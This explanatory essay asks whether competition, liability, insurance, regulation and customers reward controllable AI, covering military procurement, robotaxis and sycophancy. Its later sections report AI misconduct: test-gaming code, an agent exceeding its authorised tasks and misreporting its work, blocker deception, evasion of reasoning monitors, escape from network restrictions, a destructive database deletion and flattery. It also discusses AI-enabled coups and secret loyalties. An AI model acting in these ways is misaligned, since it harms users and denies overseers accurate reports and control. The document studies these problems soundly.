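In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, the White House used NSPM-11, its memorandum on AI in national security, to bar vendors from disabling or altering systems that the agencies have already fielded. This makes sense for a military buyer, because a commander cannot rely on a system that a supplier might switch off over a change in company policy, a billing dispute or pressure from another customer.

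The rule would have made little difference to the deployed copies of Claude, since Anthropic could not alter them anyway. A rule about fielded systems does not determine what a vendor may train into a model before delivery, which is what the government ended up arguing about. To control that training, the government would have to rely on testing, disclosure by the vendor, or contract terms such as "any lawful use". A strict version of the rule might reduce safety, because a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault could not repair it without the government's agreement.

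NSPM-11 also has a termination clause, which lets the government end a contract, the usual remedy for a buyer who dislikes a vendor's terms. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority replied that ending the contract over the same security concerns would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

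A buyer that has the right to leave a supplier still doesn't have immediate control. Even after Trump and Hegseth had called Anthropic a threat to American lives, they allowed up to six months to replace Claude. A commander who depends on a model during those months has to accept its refusals. Armed forces are in a stronger position if they pay to keep a second supplier ready.

### Whose control does competition reward?

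At least five parties could limit what a military AI system does.

| Who | How they can limit the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Refuses to start it, overrides it or stops it | May lack the time, information or authority |
| Commander | Chooses its tasks and sets its rules of engagement | May give a reckless or unlawful order |
| Vendor | Trains it to refuse, sets contract terms or declines to sell | Does not answer to voters, and the buyer can replace it |
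| Legislature | Bans uses, requires reports or withholds money | Acts slowly and may not know what the military is doing |
| Court | Blocks unlawful uses | Usually acts afterwards and defers to the military on security |

Competition mainly rewards control by the commander, because the commander's organisation is the buyer. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time Anthropic's talks collapsed. The two companies reportedly differed over how much protection that deal provided. Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business.

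A vendor has more bargaining power when its product is hard to replace. In April, while the department was removing Claude, Anthropic was briefing officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet the D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since its exclusion. A company with so many other customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon. Investors may have been impressed by the models, so the valuation does not show that customers liked the refusal.

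Operators benefit from some of the controls that commanders demand, such as a clear display and an off switch. But the department is also trying to spend less on operators, and a commander may see an operator's hesitation as another delay.

Legislatures and courts do not buy from AI vendors, so they have influence only if the law gives it to them and they use it. Congress wrote both of the statutes that Hegseth used, but neither specifies what the military may do with AI. Under an "any lawful use" term, the military may do anything the law does not prohibit. Courts may take a long time to correct a mistake. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war. Its final ruling came almost seven months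 after the designation.

### What happens if nobody can refuse?

If competition produces military AI that reliably obeys its commander, that AI may remove a safeguard against illegal orders. Arresting legislators or firing on protesters has traditionally required many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

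In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders could seize power without human support if they replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them.

Needing many people to carry out an illegal order can protect against it, because any of them might refuse or warn somebody. Suppose an order needs 200 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one will is about 98%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people are needed, the chance falls to about 18%. Adding more copies of the same AI system does not restore the protection, because copies with the same training will tend to obey or refuse together.

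Making an AI system more controllable for its commander can make the commander harder for anyone else to control, even though one person's refusal may not stop a coup and conspirators choose one another for loyalty. The usual argument that competition favours oversight treats the buyer's control as a safeguard but leaves out the question of who can stop the buyer.

One response is to let vendors build refusals into their models, but critics reply that a democracy should not leave its military policy to companies. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not Amodei, and another chief executive might impose limits for much worse reasons. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* is a statement by Thayer (2026) for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects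 to a vendor selling the military an essential system while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* partly supports this reply. It warns about political leaders controlling obedient AI, and also about *secret loyalties*, where the head of an AI company builds systems that pass security tests but later serve him. A military that trusts its vendor to decide when a weapon should refuse has little protection against this. The department's fear of undisclosed guardrails was a mild version of the same concern, even if it had no good evidence that Anthropic would hide any.

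But the reply supports democratic control, which is more than obedience to the president or the secretary of war. "Any lawful use" leaves open who decides whether a use is lawful. If the department's own lawyers decide and the system obeys, nobody outside the executive branch has a chance to object before the system acts. Congress could instead set the limits in law, require vendors to disclose every refusal they train into a model, and let independent testers check for undisclosed ones. Davidson and his co-authors make related proposals, including rules for how governments use advanced AI, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

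Refusal rules set by law would still sometimes block lawful orders, because a model can misjudge a situation just as a person can. Nuclear planners face a version of this problem, known as the always/never dilemma. The best balance probably depends on the task. Refusals are dangerous in air defence, where a delay may mean losing a ship. A system for deploying armed drones inside the country rarely needs to act within seconds, so Congress could require officials outside the chain of command to approve its use beforehand.

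Competition is unlikely to produce military AI systems that might refuse a commander's orders. Commanders have little reason to pay more for such a system, and a vendor that offers one risks losing the sale. Civilians would probably have to require them, as they did with coded locks on nuclear weapons.

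## Do liability and regulation keep human review in business?

People can usually sue a business whose AI system harms them, which is rarely possible with an army. The threat of a lawsuit can lead the business to have someone check the machine's work, in three steps:

1. A court or tribunal makes the *deployer*, the business that uses the AI system, pay for the harm.
2. The deployer's insurer, which now expects more such claims, raises the premium, sets conditions or stops covering AI.
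3. The deployer adds human review wherever it costs less than the losses it prevents.

The third step may or may not hold. Suppose a company's AI system sends 10,000 replies to customers each month, 1% of them contain a mistake, and each mistake costs the company $300. The expected monthly loss is $30,000. If staff can check a reply for $2 and catch 80% of mistakes, checking every reply costs $20,000 and saves $24,000, so review is just worth it. If a better model halves the number of mistakes, the saving drops to $12,000 and the company should stop checking every reply. It should also stop if only one in ten wronged customers asks for compensation.

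Selective checks do better. If 80 of the 100 mistakes are in the 1,000 replies that promise a customer money, checking only those replies costs $2,000 and saves $19,200. Checking them remains worthwhile after the model improves. So liability alone will tend to make companies check expensive decisions, but will seldom make them have a person approve everything.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

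In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

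The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a clear example of the first step and weaker evidence for the third. If having a person check a reply cost C$2, the award would cover 406 checks, and a busy airline's chatbot could send that many replies very quickly. Correcting the chatbot is much cheaper, and an Air Canada representative had already told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could make the correction. Liability gave the company a reason to fix its chatbot but hardly any reason to have a person check the replies.

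### Courts and invented citations

Lawyers have stronger reasons to review AI output, because they are personally responsible for what they file and can lose clients or their licence. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented, then defended the citations when challenged.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

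Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, it is weak evidence that sanctions have made people check more. The database also omits fabrications that no judge noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These litigants have no law licence to lose, and often no lawyer to check the draft.

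The penalties are often small. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. It contained seven more false or misrepresented quotes. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

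If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, a $1,000 fine justifies only 20 minutes of checking. Damage to a lawyer's reputation is probably the bigger deterrent. Some courts have also begun to require checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist. This check is a good candidate for compulsory review because anyone with access to the court records can confirm whether a case is real.

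### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers generally had to cover its mistakes like any others. They are now trying to end this "silent" coverage. In late 2025, the American insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, followed in January 2026 with three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

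By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to news reporting cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. In October the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned against broad exclusions and said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*), so insurers seem to be reacting mostly to fear of future claims.

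A broad exclusion leaves the deployer to pay for its own mistakes, which should make it more careful. But the exclusion applies no matter how careful the company is. Under Berkley's wording, a company loses the same cover whether a person checks all of its outputs or none.

Newer policies distinguish between them, at least in principle:

| Approach | Example | Reward for human review |
|---|---|---|
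| Exclude AI altogether | Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | None, since review does not restore cover |
| Insure a model's measured performance | Munich Re pays if accuracy falls below an agreed level | Indirect, since the insurer cares about accuracy however the company achieves it |
| Test the system first | Armilla examines models and risk management, and covers up to $25 million | Possible, if review is part of good risk management |
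| Ask about governance | Beazley makes structured questions a condition of cover | Possible, if the insurer can verify the answers |

Some insurers ask about human review. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that underwriters have begun to send questionnaires about staff training and human-in-the-loop protocols, and expect firms with strong controls to get better terms. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, an insurance professional told Andrews that some insurers want a human in the loop for AI-assisted messages to clients, but called the use of AI governance in underwriting "directional rather than formalized".

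The wording of older policies may create a stronger incentive to keep human review. Professional liability insurance covers human error. According to Francis-Pike and colleagues' summary of a Lloyd's Market Association report, an underwriter may agree to cover a professional who fails to notice an AI system's mistake, but will not cover a fault in the firm's own software. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives a medical example in which an AI scribe invents a note, the doctor misses the error and the patient dies. This is ordinary malpractice, and the doctor's insurer should pay. If the same note had triggered a prescription automatically, it is unclear whether the insurer would have to pay.

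So a clinic may keep a doctor in the loop partly to keep its insurance. The clinic gets this commercial reward for human review even if the doctor is bad at spotting mistakes.

A similar gap affects AI agents. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, along with its backups. It had used a valid access token that carried too many permissions. Cyber insurance usually assumes an intruder, and here there was none. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) argues that the more autonomy a company gives its agents, the less likely its policy is to cover what they do. (A person watching the agent could hardly have reacted in nine seconds. Narrower permissions would have helped more.)

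Insurers struggle to reward good human review mainly because they cannot see it. CSIS lists a company's "human-in-the-loop discipline" among the things the company knows about its own AI and its insurer does not. If an insurer has to take a company's word, the company can buy cover at the price offered to careful companies and then cut its reviewers. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce good security. AI insurers could do the same once they have enough customers to compete for.

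### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving taxis are the best-known case of a careful company beating a careless one, and Narayanan and Kapoor's leading example of the market rewarding control. In August 2023, California allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

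Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they met regulators. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the staff had meant to let a video show it, but a bad internet connection interrupted the playback. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned the following month.

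In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. By then Cruise had agreed to pay about $2.1 million in state and federal fines, and had reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permits did far more damage than the fines and settlement, because a robotaxi company can't sell rides without permits.

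Waymo kept growing, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and roughly 400,000 by February 2026, when it raised $16 billion. Its published data for 127 million driverless miles through September 2025 show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

These comparisons are Waymo's own, and they cover too few miles to show much about deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in fewer than two deaths over that distance. A Waymo study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims, which are a closer measure of legal liability. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo faced nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers.

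Safety clearly mattered in the contest between Cruise and Waymo, because the suspension kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road while Waymo added cities. But General Motors attributed its exit to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, and Waymo had a richer parent and had started years earlier. Argo AI, another self-driving company, closed in 2022 without any comparable scandal, after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Cruise might have closed even with a clean record. Most likely, the crash and the way Cruise reported it made General Motors unwilling to keep funding an expensive business that was in second place.

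The suspension was also for more than the crash, which a human driver had started. Waymo has had failures too, including cars that passed stopped school buses, which it recalled its software in December 2025 to fix, but it has kept its permits. A company that reports a fault and can correct its whole fleet at once is in a much better position with a regulator, so regulation rewards controllability.

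Waymo's cars drive without a person approving each turn, and they can request help from remote staff when the situation is unclear. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars facing dark traffic lights sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind and some cars blocked the streets. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. In this case, the pressure to perform well reduced human checking.

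### Rules that move the loss

The EU's revised *Product Liability Directive* covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer whose defective product injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data has to pay compensation even if it was not negligent. If the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

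The directive gives manufacturers a direct reason to monitor and correct their systems after sale. They remain responsible for later defects caused by their updates, or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. Critics also doubt that it will change much. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who says it keeps the limitations that made the old directive "largely ineffective".

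The EU also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Rules that require review

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

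These duties were to apply from August 2026. Six days before the deadline, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that had already paid to hire and train overseers saw their rivals get at least another 16 months without the duty. Supporters of the delay had a fair point that the technical standards were not ready, but repeated delays would encourage companies to put off complying.

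Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision. Insurers can still use AI to approve care, so the law makes them pay for human review only of the decisions most likely to hurt patients.

California has also legislated against dismissals decided by AI alone. The effect of such a rule depends on what the human reviewer has to do. A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 would have required a reviewer to gather other evidence, such as managers' evaluations and the worker's output, whenever an employer relied mainly on an AI system. A ban without such a requirement is much easier to satisfy, because a manager can just approve the AI's recommendation.

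Illinois requires audits of the companies that build the largest models. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, which buyers cannot easily do themselves. But a developer can pass its audit while a customer uses the model without human review, so these audits do not replace duties on deployers.

### When the loss never reaches the deployer

Contracts move much of the loss away from the companies best able to redesign the system. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at other model providers, though several make an exception for intellectual property claims. Under such a limit, a small business that pays $12,000 a year for a model and loses $500,000 because of the model's mistake can recover at most 2.4% of the loss. Apart from the risk of losing customers,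 the vendor has little financial reason to prevent such mistakes.

Disclaimers aimed at consumers might also work. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but lost the point because it never produced them. A company that produced its terms and had a prominent warning could do better, at least where consumer law allows it.

Many harms are also too small to sue over. Moffatt represented himself and waited 15 months after the flights for C$812. If an AI billing system overcharges 100,000 customers by $5 each, they lose $500,000 in total, but few will sue. Some people never learn that AI harmed them, such as job applicants screened out by a biased program. Class actions and regulators can combine these claims if someone first notices the pattern.

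Liability is also weak against companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Insurance could restore the incentive by charging them for the risk in advance, but exclusions remove that option. (The largest losses, from the most capable systems, raise this problem in its most serious form.)

Companies that would bear the cost of these rules also lobby to weaken them. In 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, and lawmakers later approved a text that did not classify them that way. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. It is hard to prove that lobbying caused any particular delay, but a company that expects a rule to weaken has less reason to build its products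 around it. A company that has already invested in control gains if the rule survives, so it could lobby to keep it.

### Control or paperwork

A rule rewards control when a company loses money or permission to operate if its system fails, or when an inspector can test whether the controls work. California's robotaxi permits met the first condition because Cruise could lose permission to operate if its cars failed. Parts of Article 14 of the EU AI Act could meet the second, because an inspector can ask an operator to stop the system or reverse a decision and watch what happens.

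A rule that a company can satisfy with a name on a form encourages paperwork rather than careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software that flagged them. The doctors took an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. California's law on medical decisions is stricter because it requires the doctor to consider the patient's own circumstances, but a regulator that checks only for a signature would not know whether the doctor had done so.

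A rule that requires only paperwork can also favor companies that skip real review. If real review costs $2 a decision and a signature costs 5 cents, a rule that accepts either gives the company that only signs a cost advantage of $1.95 per decision. The company that does real review would be better off under a rule that regulators could enforce, and may be better off with no rule at all, because customers would then not mistake its rival's signatures for review. Regulators can reduce this advantage by examining a sample of decisions, including how long each one took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the machine. This costs much less than reviewing every decision again, and it lets others check a company's claim to have a human in the loop.

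## Do customers pay for well-aligned AI assistants?

Lawsuits and regulators push companies to make their AI controllable. Customers could do the same by buying whichever AI assistant behaves best, since vendors would then align their models to sell more. How far this happens depends on which kinds of good behaviour customers can recognise.

### How a small model beat a large one

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It had learned to predict the next word on web pages, not to do what a customer asks. When researchers told it in French to write a story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with three more instructions to write stories.

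Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The training had three steps:

1. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI then trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their rankings.
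3. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to score higher. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores represents the chance that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. The contractors' choices determine what counts as a good answer, so nobody has to define one, and flattery scores well if the contractors like it.

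The method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, worked very well. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models were full-sized, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

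The first and third steps took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training, though the contractors cost extra. A 1.3-billion-parameter model is also far cheaper to run. This made the better-aligned product the cheaper one for customers who wanted a model that followed instructions.

But the training lowered the model's scores on public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax and tried to reduce it. Strengthening the penalty in the third step did not fully restore the scores, and it lowered the reward model's ratings of the answers. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original next-word training worked better. It reduced the losses on every test, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but it still lagged behind GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests.

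Customers had less reason than researchers to care about these losses. Such tests mostly measure question answering and classification, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for. Brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%.

InstructGPT's success is good evidence that customers value a model they can steer, but weaker evidence that they value a safe one. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, so the model usually followed harmful instructions too. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The contractors rated the small InstructGPT model above GPT-3, but it did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

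### Can alignment pay for itself?

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* uses this kind of result to argue more generally for a negative alignment tax. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, points out that the major labs all train on human or AI feedback, and argues that competition requires it. A related idea is the *alignment windfall*, which is spending that a company expects to help align much more powerful systems and also to raise its own profits within about a year. A research tool that shows scientists each step of its work might qualify, because its users need accuracy and the visible steps make the system easier to supervise.

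AE Studio lists ten techniques that it thinks show alignment improving performance. In one, a small model corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful, harmless and honest. But at least four of the ten improve results in mathematics, common-sense reasoning or planning. Another reduces the performance loss from human-feedback training, which implies that this training otherwise makes models perform worse. AE Studio wants governments to fund neglected alignment research, including the kind it does.

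Critics argue that a commercially valuable alignment method is just capability work that vendors would have developed anyway. Developers can also use human feedback to train a better spam bot, if the raters reward messages that make them want to buy something.

This dispute is partly about definitions, but it matters in practice because one round of training can combine changes that customers will pay for with others that they won't. Suppose feedback training raises what customers will pay for an assistant from 100 to 140, and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests lowers the figure to 137. Together, the two changes have a negative tax, but the refusals still cost the vendor 3, so a vendor who cares only about sales will leave them out.

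A windfall also doesn't make a safe system easier to build than a dangerous one. Alignment research could improve every assistant on the market, and the quickest way to build a very powerful AI system could still be unsafe. Supporters of the windfall idea can accept this, because they expect companies to keep building more capable AI whatever safety researchers advise. They therefore want to find safety methods that companies will adopt out of self-interest.

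### What a buyer can see

"Aligned" can describe at least three things that a buyer might want, and they differ in how easily the buyer can check them.

| What the buyer might want | What the buyer sees in ordinary use | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows instructions | Whether the result matches the request | The buyer |
| It refuses harmful requests | Refusals, including mistaken ones | Other people |
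| It has no hidden aims | Nothing, unless the aims affect its behaviour | The buyer and other people |

An assistant usually refuses an honest customer only by mistake, for example when a nurse asks about a fatal dose and it won't answer. The refusals that protect people happen in other users' conversations. Businesses that offer an assistant to the public are an exception. They suffer if it insults a customer or explains how to make a weapon, so they have a reason to pay for refusals, at least where an answer would embarrass them.

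Hidden aims are the hardest to check. A model with such aims could behave well for as long as good behaviour served them, so a buyer would learn little from a successful trial. Even developers find this difficult. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's safety findings for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. The model showed more signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings make hidden aims harder to rule out, though they don't show that the model has any. A customer usually has far fewer tools than OpenAI to check.

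### When a lapse is a product defect

Customers can punish misbehaviour that spoils the work they ordered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes wrote code that fitted only the software's tests, so it passed them but would fail in real use. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models three months later, it announced that they were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks where such behaviour was common.

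Anthropic chose these tasks and measured the results itself, so the figure needs some caution. Anthropic included it in a launch announcement, which suggests that the company expected customers to care. But it charged the same for Claude Sonnet 4 as for the model it replaced, so any reward came from extra sales rather than a higher price. The new models were also better at programming in other ways, so it is impossible to tell how many of those sales came from the reduction in cheating.

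In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with users, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

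Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Customers would have liked that improvement, but they also want an agent to stay within its permitted scope. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within that scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A vendor that trains hard for persistence may therefore get overreach as well.

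OpenAI's decision fits the idea that customers reward control, since few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. Eight days before the news of the pause, a model that OpenAI says was not GPT-6.1 Astra had got round network restrictions during training (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Regulators and the press were watching. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so the delay cost it much less than it would have with nothing else to sell.

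OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training its most capable systems by then, after cutting off their internet access. In the findings Mowshowitz discusses, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving long tasks. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported its work.

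That last fault closely resembles one of the two that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. OpenAI disclosed it in a section of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) called "Blocker Deception", but evidently decided that it could sell a model with some version of this fault. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than GPT-6.1.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mainly promotes professional-quality output, coding, computer use and lower cost, and puts safety and alignment near the end, just before prices. OpenAI did advertise one form of alignment that any customer can check, telling Bloomberg that the model's slides, documents and spreadsheets followed the user's directions more closely.

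### Why flattery sells

An assistant can also please its users by telling them what they want to hear. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. It includes praising bad work, endorsing bad decisions and dropping a correct answer when the user objects.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In an account published in May, it explained that adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it.

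Users rated this update well in private conversations. Once people could see each other's examples, it became an embarrassment that OpenAI had to fix within days. Public criticism can correct flattery this extreme, but it is less likely to catch a milder version because people have no funny screenshots to share.

Milder sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The study also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other readers. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

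They then ran two preregistered experiments on how this affects people. In one, 804 participants read an invented dispute and then either a flattering or a franker AI response. In the other, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with one of two chatbots. Both experiments used seven-point scales.

| | Invented dispute | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 points higher with flattery | 1.04 points higher |
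| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb flattery, and that training on users' ratings can make it worse.

Economists would call flattery by AI assistants a market failure. Users enjoy the flattering answer and never see a franker one, so they underestimate how much the flattery harms them. When a user owes someone an apology, the flattery also harms that person, who has no part in the sale.

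People often choose flattery even when they can compare it with alternatives. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging assistant, and a vendor could build a business serving people like them.

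### How much flattery do users want?

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one OpenAI model: one instructed to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one to flatter gently, one to flatter heavily, and one given no special instructions. They randomly assigned each of 200 Americans to discuss policy questions with one version, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

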